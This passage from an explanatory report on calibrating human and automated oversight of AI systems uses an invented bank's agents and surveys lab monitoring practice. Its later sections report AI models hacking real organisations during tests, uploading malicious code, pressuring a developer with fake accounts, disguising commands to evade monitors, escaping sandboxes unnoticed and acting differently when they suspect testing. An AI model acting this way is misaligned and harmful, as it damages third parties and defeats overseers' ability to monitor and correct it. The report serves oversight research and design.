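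The researchers also simulated two attacks on groups of agents. Both methods caught all ten attack runs in each scenario and flagged none of the harmless ones, and the rules cut token use by more than 80%. With only ten attack runs per scenario, the true miss rate could still be about 26%.

### How reliable are human reviewers?

A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful runs may be hard to find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

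Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, so staff protecting a bank's servers might be more careful. But if the bank's reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful runs, the $2 review would no longer be worth its cost at a $100,000 loss. The loss would have to reach $147,000 for the review to break even, or $400,000 if reviewers caught only 5%.

Some of these failures come from automation bias, which means agreeing with a machine against one's own judgement or the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists,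 and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The effect was smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, and corrected their own mistake in 29. Time pressure made the errors from harmful switches larger but did not make the switches more common.

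The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. At the bank, rejecting a run should therefore take no more clicks than approving it.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to the loan model, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, and others had advice from one that did not. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and the researchers' conference summary gives the share as 55% in both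 cases. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, since reviewers could still act on their own preferences. Having staff approve each loan is therefore a weak protection against discrimination.

Fatigue makes reviewers less reliable as they check more cases. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no errors up to a set number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of dangerous actions through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. These results depend on an assumed fatigue curve and a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, so they do not show what share of actions a real team should review.

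The same curve illustrates how false alarms at the bank can make reviewers miss harmful runs. If one reviewer can read 50 cases before tiring, they have about a 76% chance of recognising a harmful run at a random place in the queue with 100 alarms a day, but 29% with 590. A lower false positive rate can therefore help people stop more harmful runs, as well as save money.

Some users who get too many approval requests turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking each time. In 31, the approval request did not make the action's effect clear.

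People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of plans. Users reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but the difference suggests that the bank should ask an engineer to approve a server migration as a whole, and ask again only before a step that can't be undone.

### How to recognise rubber-stamping

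Singapore's agent framework gives two warning signs of careless review, a low override rate and short response times, but neither is enough alone. If only one run in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.99% of runs, almost the same share as someone who approves everything.

Response time can also mislead. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Yet the typical time between submission and decision rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited longer in a queue.

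Approval of the agents' code may have risen because reviewers became careless or because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues think carelessness is more likely, because approval rose most among reviewers who commented less and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. But they did not measure the quality of the agents' code directly, so they could not rule out that it had improved.

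The bank should therefore measure how long a reviewer has a case open, not how long the case waits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the agent's work. A reviewer who spends eight seconds each on a five-step run and a 50-step run is probably not reading the longer one. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

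Planted test cases measure the catch rate more directly. Each month, the bank could place 20 harmless copies of known bad runs in the review queue and count how many its staff catch. If they catch 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Several months of results would narrow that range and give the bank a measured catch rate to use in its cost calculation.

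If the catch rate falls, the bank can give each person fewer alarms or rotate staff between tasks. Yu and colleagues also suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by one reviewer, though they did not test these remedies.

### How much to check each of the bank's systems

For the loan model, software already checks every input and score, so the bank only has to decide which applications staff should read. Suppose a half-hour manual review costs $25 and catches half of all serious errors, each of which would cost $5,000. If an ordinary application has a 0.2% chance of such an error, reviewing it saves an average of $5, which is less than the review costs. If the applicant's documents contradict each other and the chance is 5%, the review saves an average of $125. Staff should read the applications with contradictory documents, and the bank should look for discrimination by comparing results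 across all applicants.

A cheap judge should check every answer the chatbot gives. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and the judge has the same sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.98) as the earlier one, about 4% of the answers it flags are wrong. If a mistake costs $50 and a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, reading a flagged answer is worth about $1.70, slightly less than the $2 it costs. If a mistake costs $500, as a wrong mortgage fee might, reading the answer is worth about $17. Staff should read flagged answers about fees and other subjects where mistakes are costly, plus a random sample to find faults that the judge misses.

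The IT agent needs the most varied checking because some of its actions can do far more damage than others. Fixed rules can clear runs that only read harmless data, and a judge can check the rest. People should approve in advance any action, such as deleting a production database, that is hard to undo and could cause a very large loss. For an ordinary password reset, the phone confirmation and a later check of flagged runs are usually enough.

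| | Loan model | Support chatbot | IT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated checks** | Every input and score | Every answer, with a cheap judge | Every run by fixed rules; a judge for actions that change something |
| **Human review before the result takes effect** | Contradictory or unusual applications | None for ordinary answers | Irreversible actions with very large possible losses |
| **Human review afterwards** | Results by score band and group | Flagged answers on costly subjects; a random sample | Flagged runs; a random sample |

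The chance of failure can affect these choices more than any price in the calculation. If one agent run in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, reading every run at $2 each would be worth the cost once the avoidable loss from a harmful run exceeded $2,500.

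## How do AI laboratories monitor their own models?

The laboratories whose models power products like the bank's chatbot and IT agent must also decide how much to check, at far larger volumes. OpenAI uses a model to review almost everything its staff's coding agents do, but only afterwards. Anthropic blocks some actions before they happen, but until August 2026 it generally checked only a sample of its pre-release tests, and only after the tests had finished. In some of those tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' computers, and Anthropic took months to notice.

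### Checks on customers' use

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden, to check what customers send to its generally released models and what the models write back. The classifiers work in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Firms that test the models' hacking skills and some early-access partners use versions with weaker cyber safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 runs without them. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing rules for the partners who use Mythos 5.

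Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates organised abuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from a network of fake dating apps to systems for tracking dissidents. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common misuse is or how much of it the team misses.

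OpenAI looks for patterns across customers' requests too, within the limits of the privacy system it previewed in August.

A classifier can also be switched off without anyone noticing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers failed to cover 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day, four times the traffic of the bank's chatbot. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and revised the risk verdict it had published in February. Since a lack of alarms can mean either that a classifier found nothing or that it isn't running, the bank could send a known bad message through every channel each day and check that an alarm follows.

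### Checks on the staff's own agents

A laboratory's internal agents can work on its code and unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats catastrophic harm from customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

OpenAI monitors 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. When the company described the system, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. It reads the whole run, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. OpenAI sends the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. These checks happen after the agent acts. A faster monitor could eventually check actions beforehand, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand.

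In five months, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of runs. No real run reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 runs raised moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is no more than one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. OpenAI's findings included agents that disguised commands to get past monitors and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet.

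The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because employees report only what they notice, and a failure that both missed would not be counted. The unmonitored 0.1% comes mainly from bespoke or local setups, where agents may behave differently from the rest. A monitor may also share the blind spots of an agent built on the same model, so OpenAI has several monitors, including older models, read each run.

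Anthropic also reviews what its staff's agents have done, and it adds safeguards that apply beforehand. The most autonomous agents run either in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) or under the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode. Software also reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. By 31 August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, but it did not give a percentage.

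Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April, Anthropic clarified that its simulated attacks had tested only one key component of its monitoring system. A security commentator's reading of the August report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights a group of internal agents that ran unmonitored and were discovered only because they deleted jobs.

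METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied internal agents at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. METR concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge.

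| Use | Share covered | Timing | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: staff's coding agents** | 99.9% of traffic | After the action | People review serious cases within 30 minutes |
| **Anthropic: staff's agents** | Most internal use of frontier agents | After the action, with barriers beforehand for the most autonomous agents | The barriers block the action |
| **Anthropic: customers of released models** | Inputs and outputs, except where Anthropic has reduced the safeguards | Real time | The classifier blocks the activity |
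| **Anthropic: pre-release tests until July 2026** | Generally a sample | Mostly afterwards | Depended on later review |
| **Anthropic: internal hacking tests since August 2026** | Attempts to escape, or unexpected internet access | Before the tool call | The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |

### How Claude broke into real systems unnoticed

Laboratories measure a model's hacking skills with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic ran some of these with an outside firm, Irregular, and told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

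Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic learned from its own monitoring that its models had affected outside organisations during testing. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic tried to contact the three victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents either.

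In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one firm's application, then stopped when it concluded that the firm was real.

In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it. PyPI's automated security software removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic's logs held a record of the whole attack that nobody searched for until July.

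Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set the agent had missed. One incident in the set, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone undetected for six to eight months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, which narrowed them to 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

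Keeping whole traces made this search possible, but neither people nor automated systems had read many of them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had been sampling 0.2% of this kind of run. The four incidents took place in seven runs, so a random sample at that rate had a 1.4% chance of including any of those runs.

### Incidents beyond Anthropic's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. This time the internet connection was deliberate. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to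 approve malicious code.

AISI discovered a separate case through an ordinary computer security alert. A configuration error had made a hacking exercise impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. AISI also uses a model to count attempts at cheating, but treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported milder cases from its tests and its staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and notified the US government agencies that owned some of the websites. Few companies ask their agents to hack anything, but office agents fill in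 forms and fetch data every day, so these cases matter to a bank.

### Which monitors would have caught the attacks?

In September, Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | When it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **New live monitors for tests** | Before the action | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| **Cyber classifiers supplied with Claude Fable 5** | Real time | Would have blocked all three |
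| **Auto mode classifiers** | Before the action | Would have blocked two of three |
| **New monitors that read Claude's reasoning** | Afterwards | Missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

Anthropic already knew about these attacks when it ran the tests, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack. They do show that much of the protection already existed, since the classifiers supplied with Fable 5 would have stopped all three attacks. However, laboratories switch off such safeguards in hacking tests to measure what a model can do.

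The miss in the last row happened because Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. The monitor treated this description as true and therefore detected no real harm. Anthropic's investigators had made a similar mistake in July, when they took the model's reasoning largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

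They later reran the model from various points in the trace with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, but made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. In September, Anthropic concluded that the model had been biased towards explanations that let it continue, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had written.

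For the bank, this is a reason to have one judge read only the agent's actions and their results.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused its hacking tests, moved high-risk ones into stronger sandboxes and added the live classifier. It also asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- verify before every test that the sandbox has no internet connection, unless the test requires one;
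- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins;
- make sure that the exercise can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways in;
- state what is off limits as an instruction ("do not access the internet") and not as a fact about the environment;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that leaves the permitted scope.

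AISI also paused its highest-risk tests. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, and could resume most of its work.

Faster alerts help only if reviewers take them seriously. In spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. Human reviewers dismissed some flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents and is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

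### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August risk report, which covers February to July 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It bases this estimate on its view that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without its knowledge. It also expects safeguards to stop much of the harm that known problems might cause, but considers them only "somewhat likely" to succeed against a pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered.

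On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

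METR's reviewers were particularly doubtful about Anthropic's monitoring. They had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The incidents give some independent support to that view, since four attacks had sat in Anthropic's records for weeks or months.

METR's reason for agreeing will not last, because each more capable model weakens the argument METR found most convincing and makes safety depend more on the safeguards it found least convincing. Similarly, if the bank considers its IT agent safe because it can't reach the payment system, that argument fails once somebody gives the agent access, and safety then depends entirely on approvals and monitoring.

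METR described its review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's document, so the reviewers were judging the company's description of its monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

METR got much more access for two publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research had been low in July, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other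 developers move faster.

The reviewers had more information, but the public could check little of it. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers of the published Illinois audits will have similar difficulty checking the findings.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four hacking incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

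### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of models before their release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

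One of these properties was that models needed written reasoning to solve hard problems, which gave monitors something to read. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. The figures come from a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

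Monitoring only a model's actions has also become less reliable. In a simulated sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

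Monitors that read a model's reasoning have different weaknesses from those that don't. Mythos 5's explanations misled a monitor of the first kind, and Mythos 5.2 got past one of the second. Running both should catch more than running either alone, though nobody has shown how much more. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### When a model suspects a test

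In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It did not necessarily believe this, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as usual. But AISI also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether they are being monitored, so a good test result is no longer clear evidence of how a model will behave in use.

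Tests can reveal less about a model if it behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful action. If suspicion makes no difference, then by the rule of three the rate of harmful actions in similar situations is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs and behaved better because of it, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Forty runs without a harmful action are compatible with a rate as high as 7%.

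Even the 40 may be too many, because counting written suspicions misses cases where a model suspects a test without writing it down. Anthropic used tools to examine the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model had suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in its reasoning, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

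Anthropic recreated elements of the Mythos 5 attack in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the apparent progress since the summer comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. But whenever the newer models took a harmful action in the recreated attack, they had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment can't show what they would do in a real system.

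More realistic tests may help. In one experiment, four models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did little better than chance at telling a set of simulated coding tasks from real use. The bank could try something similar by copying real tickets, including their typos and irrelevant details, into a safe copy of its systems. It could then compare how often the IT agent breaks a rule there with how often it does so in live traces of the same kind of ticket. If the agent opens the wrong folder in one test run in 1,000 but in five live runs in 1,000, the bank should use the live figure to decide how closely to watch it.

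## How can limits change with a system's record?

If the bank finds from live traces that its IT agent breaks a rule in five out of 1,000 runs, it has to decide whether to read more runs, remove a permission or change nothing. It can decide case by case or set rules in advance for which results will tighten the agent's limits and which will loosen them. Manufacturers have long used such rules to decide how many goods to inspect in each delivery, and Utah uses a staged version for AI that prescribes drugs. The rules work well for common, minor failures, but a clean record is poor evidence about rare, severe ones, so the bank needs fixed limits for those.

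### The limits and how organisations set them

Five kinds of limit are in common use:

| Limit | What it controls | Example for the IT agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Call rate** | How often the agent may use a tool | Two restarts of live servers an hour |
| **Spending cap** | How much the agent may spend | $500 a day in model fees |
| **Tool permission** | Which tools and data the agent can reach | Staff directory yes, payroll no |
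| **Required approval** | Which actions wait for a person | Deleting a database |
| **Share reviewed** | How many runs a person reads | 200 of each day's 10,000 |

Caps on call rates and spending limit the damage even when nobody knows something is wrong. If an intruder takes over the agent at 8 pm, it can restart at most 24 live servers by 8 am. IMDA recommends building limits into the surrounding software where possible, because an agent that has only been told to avoid a tool may still call it. It also recommends blocking an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached.

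A fixed limit stays the same whatever the system's record. At Bank of Singapore, for example, AI agents that draft memos on how clients acquired their wealth start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and a human reviewer gives final approval to each memo. A limit set by risk tier depends on the kind of task, so a password reset gets less scrutiny than a security change. An adaptive limit also depends on the system's results. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to auditing some afterwards, and an adaptive limit could move an agent up or down that scale.

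### Risk tiers at Dayos and approvals in CodeBuddy

Before Dayos, the software company whose agent handles its IT tickets, switched the agent on, it scored every type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Could someone undo it? Could a person realistically review each step? The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
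|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket with the user; a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks |
| **2** | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| **3** | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The tiers are easy to explain and enforce, but ticket names can be misleading. When an employee of the invented bank asks for access to a shared folder, the ticket is both an access request (tier 1) and a permissions change (tier 3). The bank would do better to sort tickets by their effect. Opening the canteen-menu folder could go in tier 1 and opening the payroll folder in tier 3.

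Dayos plans to reassess some tier 3 actions as safeguards improve and are proven in real use. It would then be using evidence to loosen a limit, but by judgement, not by a stated rule. IMDA's account also doesn't give the size of the cross-section that the reviewer audits, so an outsider can't work out how high a failure rate the audits could miss.

The Chinese technology company Tencent sets approvals by type of action in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. The agent can read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit a file, run a command or contact another website. Permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a command is permanent for that project or command. Users and organisations can choose looser or stricter defaults for each project.

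Each permanent approval loosens the agent's limits a little further, and nothing in the agent's later record tightens them again. CodeBuddy partly compensates by checking for suspicious commands. If an engineer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and the agent later adds a step that writes an unexpected file, the software can prompt the engineer for approval again.

Users may also approve more actions for reasons unrelated to an agent's record, as Anthropic's paid testers did when they refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. A long series of approvals is therefore weak evidence for removing the approval step, and the bank should base that decision on agent runs that someone has checked carefully. It could also let each standing approval expire after, say, 90 days, so that permission granted in March does not still apply in December just because nobody revoked it.

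### Switching rules from factory inspection

A buyer of 10,000 screws can't measure them all, so an inspector measures a sample and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains few enough faults. The international standard for this method, called acceptance sampling, is ISO 2859-1. It has three levels of strictness, starting with normal inspection. Tightened inspection usually allows fewer faults in a sample of the same size, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample.

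SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out when an inspector moves between them, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* does the same for the older US military standard and its civilian counterpart:

| Change | ISO 2859-1 | MIL-STD-105E |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal to tightened** | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches not accepted | Two of five consecutive batches rejected |
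| **Tightened to normal** | Five consecutive batches accepted | Five consecutive batches not rejected |
| **Tightened to stopping** | Five batches not accepted while on tightened inspection | Five consecutive batches remain on tightened inspection |
| **Normal to reduced** | Switching score of at least 30 | Ten consecutive batches not rejected |
| **Reduced to normal** | One batch not accepted | One batch not accepted |

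"Stopping" means that the buyer no longer accepts batches on the strength of a sample until the supplier has fixed the problem.

Suppliers earn reduced inspection by building up a switching score. If the plan allows two or more faults per sample, a batch adds three points if it would also have passed at the next stricter quality level, and otherwise resets the score to zero. If the plan allows only one fault or none, each accepted batch adds two points and each failed batch resets the score. A supplier needs at least 10 good batches in a row under the first rule, or 15 under the second, to qualify.

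Under these rules, trust takes longer to gain than to lose. According to ISO (1999), tightened inspection protects the consumer when quality falls, while reduced inspection is an incentive that the responsible authority may choose to grant. The standard lists data, records and administrative procedures among the things an inspector can sample, so applying it to a day's work by an IT agent is plausible.

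### Six weeks of results for the bank's agent

Suppose the bank treats each working day's 10,000 runs as a batch and counts a run as a failure if the agent did the wrong thing or broke a rule. Under normal inspection, staff read 200 random runs and accept the day if they find at most two failures. A day with at most one failure adds three points to the switching score. Under tightened inspection, staff still read 200 runs but allow at most one failure. Under reduced inspection, they read 80 runs and allow at most one failure.

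| Working days | Inspection | Failures found each day | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–4** | Normal | 0, 1, 0, 2 | All accepted, but day 4 resets the score to zero |
| **5–14** | Normal | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | Score reaches 30; reduced inspection from day 15 |
| **15–18** | Reduced | 0, 0, 1, 3 | Day 18 not accepted; normal inspection from day 19 |
| **19–20** | Normal | 4, 3 | Neither day accepted; tightened inspection from day 21 |
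| **21–27** | Tightened | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | Two days not accepted, then five accepted; normal inspection from day 28 |

The problems began when the provider updated the agent's model on the evening of day 16. Staff corrected the agent's instructions on day 22, and the results improved. If three more days' work had failed under tightened inspection, the bank would have taken the agent offline.

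For ordinary failures, the rule distinguishes well between a good agent and a mediocre one. An agent that fails in 0.1% of runs has an 84% chance of earning reduced inspection in its first ten days, while one that fails in 0.5% of runs has a 5% chance. If ten accepted days were enough, as in the older standard's chart, the mediocre agent's chance would be 44%.

A buyer can send back a rejected batch of screws before anyone uses it, but the agent's runs have already taken effect by the time staff read them. If staff reject day 18, they can only search the rest of that day's runs for similar failures, undo what can be undone, and restrict the agent from then on.

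### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that its AI could issue first prescriptions for acne in Utah, under an agreement that relaxes some state rules for 12 months. Some of the limits are fixed. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can prescribe only preapproved treatments applied to the skin, not pills, and does not cover severe acne.

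A Utah medical company's plan changes the amount of checking in three stages, according to the company's own description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Utah had already agreed to a similar plan with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the stages of that plan.

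| | Nolla: first prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicians approve every case beforehand** | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| **Physicians review every case afterwards** | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| **Physicians review a sample** | 10% a month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | 5–10% a month |
| **Conditions for moving on** | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, at least four weeks in stage one and eight in stage two, written approval from the state | Benchmarks such as agreement with physicians, without numerical pass marks |

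Accounts of Nolla's review schedule differ. The company describes two physicians independently checking each early prescription, then reviews at least weekly in stage two and a monthly sample in stage three. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician checking each early prescription, then daily reviews in stage two and a weekly sample in stage three.

Numerical pass marks make it harder to approve a system without enough scrutiny, but 100 patients is a small sample. If each patient receives one prescription, a system whose true rate of agreement with physicians is 93% still has a 29% chance of reaching the 95% mark. One with a true rate of 96%, roughly the figure Nolla reports from earlier cases, has a 21% chance of missing it. The condition on serious adverse events is also a weak test at first. If the true rate of these events were 1%, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the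 first 100 patients. After another 500 patients, that chance would be below 1%, but those 500 receive their prescriptions before a physician sees them.

Agreement between a physician and an AI is also an imperfect measure, since both can make the same mistake. Doctronic has to report its agreement rates for approvals and refusals separately. A combined rate could be high even for a system that handles easy approvals well but wrongly refuses patients who need their medicine.

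On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The state refused the next day, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approved every renewal, and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the ratings of reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

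The state's answer is convincing for the first phase but less so for the later ones, when Doctronic's AI will act before a physician has looked at the case. Academics are also divided. Health-law scholar Michelle Mello counts the staged reviews among the pilot's meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

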